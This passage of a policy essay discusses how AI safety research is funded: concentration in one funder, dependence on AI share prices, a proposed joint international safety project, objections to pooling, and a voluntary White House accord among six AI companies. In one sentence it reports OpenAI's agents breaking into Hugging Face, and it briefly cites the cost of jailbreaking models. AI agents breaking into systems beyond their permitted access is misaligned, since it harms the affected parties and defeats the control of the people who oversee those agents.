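This speed has advantages, but it also leaves the field exposed to one funder's mistakes. If a few grantmakers share a false belief about which approaches are promising, the many laboratories they support may amount to a single attempt. Coefficient Giving partly hedges against this, since one of its teams plans for powerful AI arriving within a few years while the others cover a range of possible dates, but these teams all belong to the same organisation. A government fund that chose projects through a different process would add more variety to the field than the same money spent through the existing process.

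The published figures don't show how concentrated safety research is overall, because they leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own researchers. But companies may keep the results of that work secret. For research that outsiders can use, one funder's position matters a great deal.

### Money that rises and falls with AI

Much of the new money for AI safety is likely to come from people who have grown rich from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a September 2026 projection by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving. Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Only some of this would go to AI safety, and Coefficient Giving calls the amount and timing unclear. Resolution also hopes for money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's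 listing.

The value of such gifts depends on share prices. If a charity expects a fixed number of shares and the price falls by a third, the gift loses a third of its value. Laboratories need steadier income, because researchers will not move for a job that may disappear after one bad month on the stock market.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how investors value those companies. Redwood, for example, helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and its main backer is planning for a future in which much more philanthropic money comes from AI shares. Even an honest investigator may hesitate to publish a finding that would reduce next year's donations.

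One advantage of linking safety funding to AI share prices is that, if shares rise when companies are advancing quickly, the most money will be available when it is most urgently needed. If investment collapses and progress slows, researchers will have less money but more time. However, share prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with capability, such as higher interest rates, and the models already in use would be just as dangerous as before.

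Governments could steady the funding without replacing private donors. Suppose a research fund gets 60 per cent of its income from AI shares. If their price halves, the fund loses 30 per cent of its income. If governments promised enough money to reduce that 60 per cent to 20, the same fall would cost the fund only 10 per cent. Pooling would also weaken each donor's influence. For example, OpenAI pays for a fifth of the Alignment Project, but expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals.

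### What a joint project could add

A few more large donors might solve a shortage of money, but safety researchers also need access to the most advanced models, which is harder to buy. The 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed an international Safety Project that aimed to provide this access as well as funding. Outside researchers can't tell whether a method works on the strongest models without studying them. SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only because OpenAI let it test the model with the outer filters switched off.

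A charity can ask for access of this kind, but a government has more to offer in return and more ways to insist. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to leading models and more than 100 technical staff. A joint project could negotiate once on behalf of many countries, so developers would not have to protect their secrets in twenty national laboratories. It could also share its access with small research groups that no developer would deal with separately.

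OpenAI argues more generally for outside research, on the grounds that no single organisation can ensure that artificial general intelligence is safe and benefits everyone, and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading developers. The point about ideas is consistent with the earlier finding that attempts are more valuable when they fail for different reasons, although a company may also find it convenient to pay others for research instead of delaying its own products.

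Trust is another reason for working together. If an American company announces that its model has passed an American test, a Chinese regulator has little reason to believe it, and vice versa. Researchers from both countries could design the test jointly, repeat each other's experiments and agree on what a pass means. The UK government took a small step in this direction when it appointed outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, to advise the Alignment Project. An advisory board lends some credibility to the choice of projects, but a rival government would probably not rely on the results unless its own scientists had seen the evidence.

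The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that nations and companies collaborate on research. Tests and ways of verifying developers' claims look like the best candidates, since they lose much of their value if only one side accepts them. By contrast, a better method for training a company's own model helps that company even if no one else accepts it.

Joint research may also make parties more likely to use the results. Engineers who build a safeguard together take unpublished know-how back to their employers. In the two-stage model, this raises adoption as well as knowledge. Suppose one laboratory produces a K of 0.8, but the least careful developer's adoption is 0.3, so safety is 0.24. A joint project that produced a K of only 0.6 but led that developer to double its adoption would raise safety to 0.36.

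The list of funders gives this argument only weak support. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models FAR.AI could not fully break in July 2026, pay into the Alignment Project, while Google and xAI, whose models it broke cheaply, do not. Paying for joint research may make companies more careful, but it is at least as likely that companies that already care about safety are more willing to pay. If so, a voluntary fund will attract the developers that need the least encouragement. Organisers should therefore try especially hard to recruit the others, perhaps by asking them for engineers before money.

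### Four objections to pooling

Joint projects take time to set up, while a single grant can be arranged in weeks. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he leads, which will encourage other mathematicians to work on AI safety. For a joint project, governments would have to agree on a budget, a site, a director and rules for handling secrets. Suppose this takes two years, and the project then does twice as much useful research a month as a laboratory that started six weeks after its first conversation with a funder. If both sets of talks began on the same day, the joint project would take almost four years from that day to catch up. If it did four times as much research a month, it would still take more than two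 and a half years.

Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. This is a strong argument against waiting for a treaty before funding anything, but a weaker one against pooling, because governments can start by adding money to an existing programme, as Australia did when it joined the Alignment Project.

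Leakage is harder to deal with. A project that gives researchers from many countries access to the most advanced models could also teach them how to build such models. The security needed to prevent this could make the project slow and unpleasant to work in, and after a single theft developers might refuse to take part. The risk depends on the type of research. Mathematical theory needs little access to secrets, and Resolution plans to do without large training runs, but researchers who study the internal workings of a leading model need much more access. A joint project could begin with theory and with tests that developers run on their own premises, and leave research on the models themselves to smaller groups with strict security.

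With many payers, each may also feel less responsible for the outcome. If closer supervision would save the project $10 million, a country that pays 5 per cent of the bill saves only $500,000 by providing it. Ministers can cite their subscription as proof that they have acted, and developers can use the project as a reason to do less research of their own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also warns that the Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems. Giving one director clear authority would help with supervision. Preventing companies from cutting their own research would require making them report what they spend on it.

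Rivals may refuse to take part. President Trump has rejected working with China on AI safety, so a project that depends on both governments is unrealistic for now. Scientists from the two countries can still meet, as they did in Venice, and either side can use what the other publishes. A refusal therefore does fairly little harm to the best-shot part of the work. Two rival programmes might even find more than a single programme would, if they tried different approaches. But the refusal prevents work that needs consent, such as inspecting each other's developers, running a test together on an unreleased model or paying a lagging developer to improve.

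Other countries can start without the United States or China. The Alignment Project brings together public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, and no American or Chinese government agency is among its funders. Such a group could pay for research, publish it, and build a record that would make it easier for the larger powers to join after a change of policy, just as a visible record helped Weber's growing groups to coordinate. But most of the leading developers are American, so a project without the United States would have trouble getting access to them, which is one of the main reasons for having a project.

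### A common floor for six companies

The United States has tried to raise safety practice among its own companies by a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, reported. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not refer only to systems that surpass people.)

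*加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that stop its models from breaking into technical systems, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. Independent outsiders should then evaluate these arrangements, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems the evaluators find. Companies also commit to monitoring what their models can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meeting regularly to develop standards.

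Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force and sets no penalties for breaking it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into law.

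The accord's main strength is that it includes developers with poor safeguards as well as those with good ones. All four companies in FAR.AI's July comparison signed, including xAI, whose model cost $58 to break. The regular meetings could help too, since a company is more likely to test thoroughly if it expects its rivals to do the same.

But the four layers require procedures, so two companies could both appoint auditors and committees while one had far better safeguards. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard is more demanding in this respect because it lists specific defences. The companies could close much of the gap by adopting such a list at one of their meetings and letting outside evaluators publish who met it.

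Without a penalty, the accord works best for companies that would be careful if they could rely on one another. A company that is behind in the race may need a penalty as well as a standard, like the reluctant party in the running example. The accord also doesn't limit the companies' speed.

The accord also covers only six companies. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it, though both help fund the Alignment Project, and neither has any Chinese developer. The accord therefore sets a minimum standard for only part of the industry, and an attacker can still misuse a capable model from a developer that has not signed.

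### Matching the payers to the work

Barrett's argument suggests funding each task separately rather than through one fund for all of AI safety. Basic alignment research can make good use of a single large funder, and it already has one. The most useful new funders would choose their own projects and promise steady support for several years. Not every country needs to contribute, and delaying research until they all do would be a mistake.

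Evaluation tools cost less but need a broader group of funders, because a test that only one company or government trusts cannot reassure the others. Some of the money should come from funders who own no shares in the companies being tested. Governments are well placed to provide it, and they can also bargain for access to models before release.

Each developer should normally pay for the safeguards in its own products. A company that earns money from a model can include the cost of safety in its price, while a public subsidy would reward the companies that had spent least on safety. The public still has to pay for someone to check the safeguards, and it has to accept somewhat higher prices or more refusals.

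The right response to a lagging developer depends on why it lags. A small company or a laboratory in a poorer country may lack engineers, and a shared fund can then supply ready-made safeguards and people to install them. For a rich company that lags by choice, the response has to be a legal standard or the threat of losing customers and markets, much as the Montreal Protocol threatened countries with a loss of trade. If the developer is in a country that accepts neither standards nor inspection, conditional payments may be the only option left. A single willing payer could provide them, but it would need a way to verify that the developer had done what it was paid to do.

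| Activity | Likely rule | Who needs to pay | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic alignment research | Best-shot for a single answer, closer to summation when teams try different approaches | One large funder or a few, choosing projects independently | Researchers, computing and independent checks of promising results |
| Evaluation tools | Best-shot for designing a test, weakest-link for applying it | Several governments and philanthropies, so that no developer controls the result | Tests that rivals accept, access to unreleased models and trained evaluators |
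| Safeguards in deployed models | Weakest-link among developers whose models are capable enough to do serious harm | Each developer for its own models, with public money for enforcement | Engineering, monitoring and time to fix a model before release |
| Help for lagging developers | Weakest-link, though help in kind adds up | Whoever has most to lose, even if that is a single party | Cheap, portable safeguards, engineers on loan and payments conditional on proof of use |
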